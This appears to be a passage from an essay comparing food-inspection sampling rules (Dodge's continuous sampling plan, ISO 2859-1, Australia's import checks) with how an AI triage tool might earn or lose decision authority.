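This arrangement makes practical sense because the business controls the slicers, the drains and the cold store, and only it can keep a doubtful lot off the truck. If a software supplier were responsible instead, the business would have less reason to clean properly or to pay for the culture. A contract can still require the supplier to reimburse the business for a faulty tool. The wrongly reassured caller's family may have no one to hold liable, but a customer who falls ill from contaminated meat has an obvious defendant if investigators can trace the meat.

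### Inspection rules that relax and tighten

Food inspection uses a form of staged autonomy in which inspectors check less after a good record and resume full checks after a failure. Harold Dodge, an engineer at Bell Telephone Laboratories, published the basic plan in 1943 for goods coming off a production line. An inspector checks every item until i in a row have passed, then checks a randomly chosen fraction f of the items until she finds a defect, when she goes back to checking every item.

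If a share p of items is defective, the average share she inspects over the long run is

f / (f + (1 − f)(1 − p)^i)

With p = 1%, i = 100 and f = 5%, full inspection lasts about 173 items on average, because defects keep restarting the count. The sampling phase then lasts about 2,000 items, of which she inspects 100. Altogether she inspects 273 of 2,173 items, or about 13%. The next table assumes that she recognises and removes every defect.

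| Defect rate (p) | Average share inspected | Defects that get through, per 10,000 items |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5% | 9 |
| 1% | 13% | 87 |
| 2.5% | 40% | 150 |
| 5% | 90% | 51 |

Under this plan, a good process gets light inspection, while a bad one spends most of its time under full inspection. As long as the defect rate is steady, the average share of defects among the original items that get through never exceeds about 1.5%, a peak it reaches when the process is between these extremes. Dodge could therefore promise a buyer a limit on the average share of defects without knowing how good the factory was.

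Inspectors who judge whole lots from samples use similar rules. Under the international standard ISO 2859-1, they switch from normal to tightened inspection once two lots fail within a run of five. They return to normal inspection after five consecutive lots pass. If five lots fail under tightened inspection, they stop sampling until the producer has improved the process.

Australia applies the idea to imports. For foods it classes as higher-risk, such as some cheeses and cooked prawns, it inspects every consignment from a producer until five in a row have passed. The inspection rate then falls to 25%, and to 5% after another 20 passes. One failure returns the producer to 100%. When inspectors select a higher-risk consignment, the importer must hold it until the test results arrive. Other foods start at 5%, and importers can usually distribute them during testing.

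Australia requires much less evidence than Dodge's example does. A producer with a 10% failure rate has a 59% chance of passing its first five inspections, and even 25 consecutive passes are compatible with a failure rate of 11%. In the long run, inspectors would check about 26% of that producer's consignments, compared with 6% for a producer with a 1% failure rate. This standard is reasonable for border checks, which add to the producer's and importer's own controls, but it would be a poor basis for removing those controls.

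The most useful feature of these plans for AI is that a rule set in advance automatically restores full checking after a failure, so nobody has to argue about the response. Utah's Doctronic agreement lacks such a rule. The record also applies to a particular producer and food, so good results with dried pasta don't loosen the checks on cooked meat. An AI tool should likewise earn authority separately for each action and type of case.

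The counting rule is harder to transfer. Any item on Dodge's production line can reveal a fault in the process, but a triage tool can miss contamination only when a lot is contaminated, so only contaminated lots should count. If 1% of lots are contaminated, a tool that rated every lot safe would have a 37% chance of getting 100 decisions in a row right.

Dodge's plan also returns to light inspection after enough clean items, even if no one has found the cause of the defect. That would be unsafe with *Listeria* in a slicer, because the bacteria can disappear from test results for weeks and then come back.

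The largest difference is in what happens before anyone detects a failure. While the inspector checks a fraction f of items, she finds an average of one in every 1/f defects, so an average of 1/f − 1 defects get through before she finds one and full inspection begins. At f = 5%, that average is 19 whatever the defect rate, though a lower rate spreads them over a longer time. If she recognises only 80% of the defects she checks, the average rises to 24.

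Unlike 19 faulty telephones, which a manufacturer can replace, 19 contaminated lots of corned beef could cause an outbreak before the rule triggered a response. The plant should therefore keep testing every lot before release, even after a long clean record. At a port, inspectors open only a handful of containers a day and already miss many bad shipments for each one they catch, so a tool that improves their odds of finding bad shipments can take over much of the decision about which containers to open.
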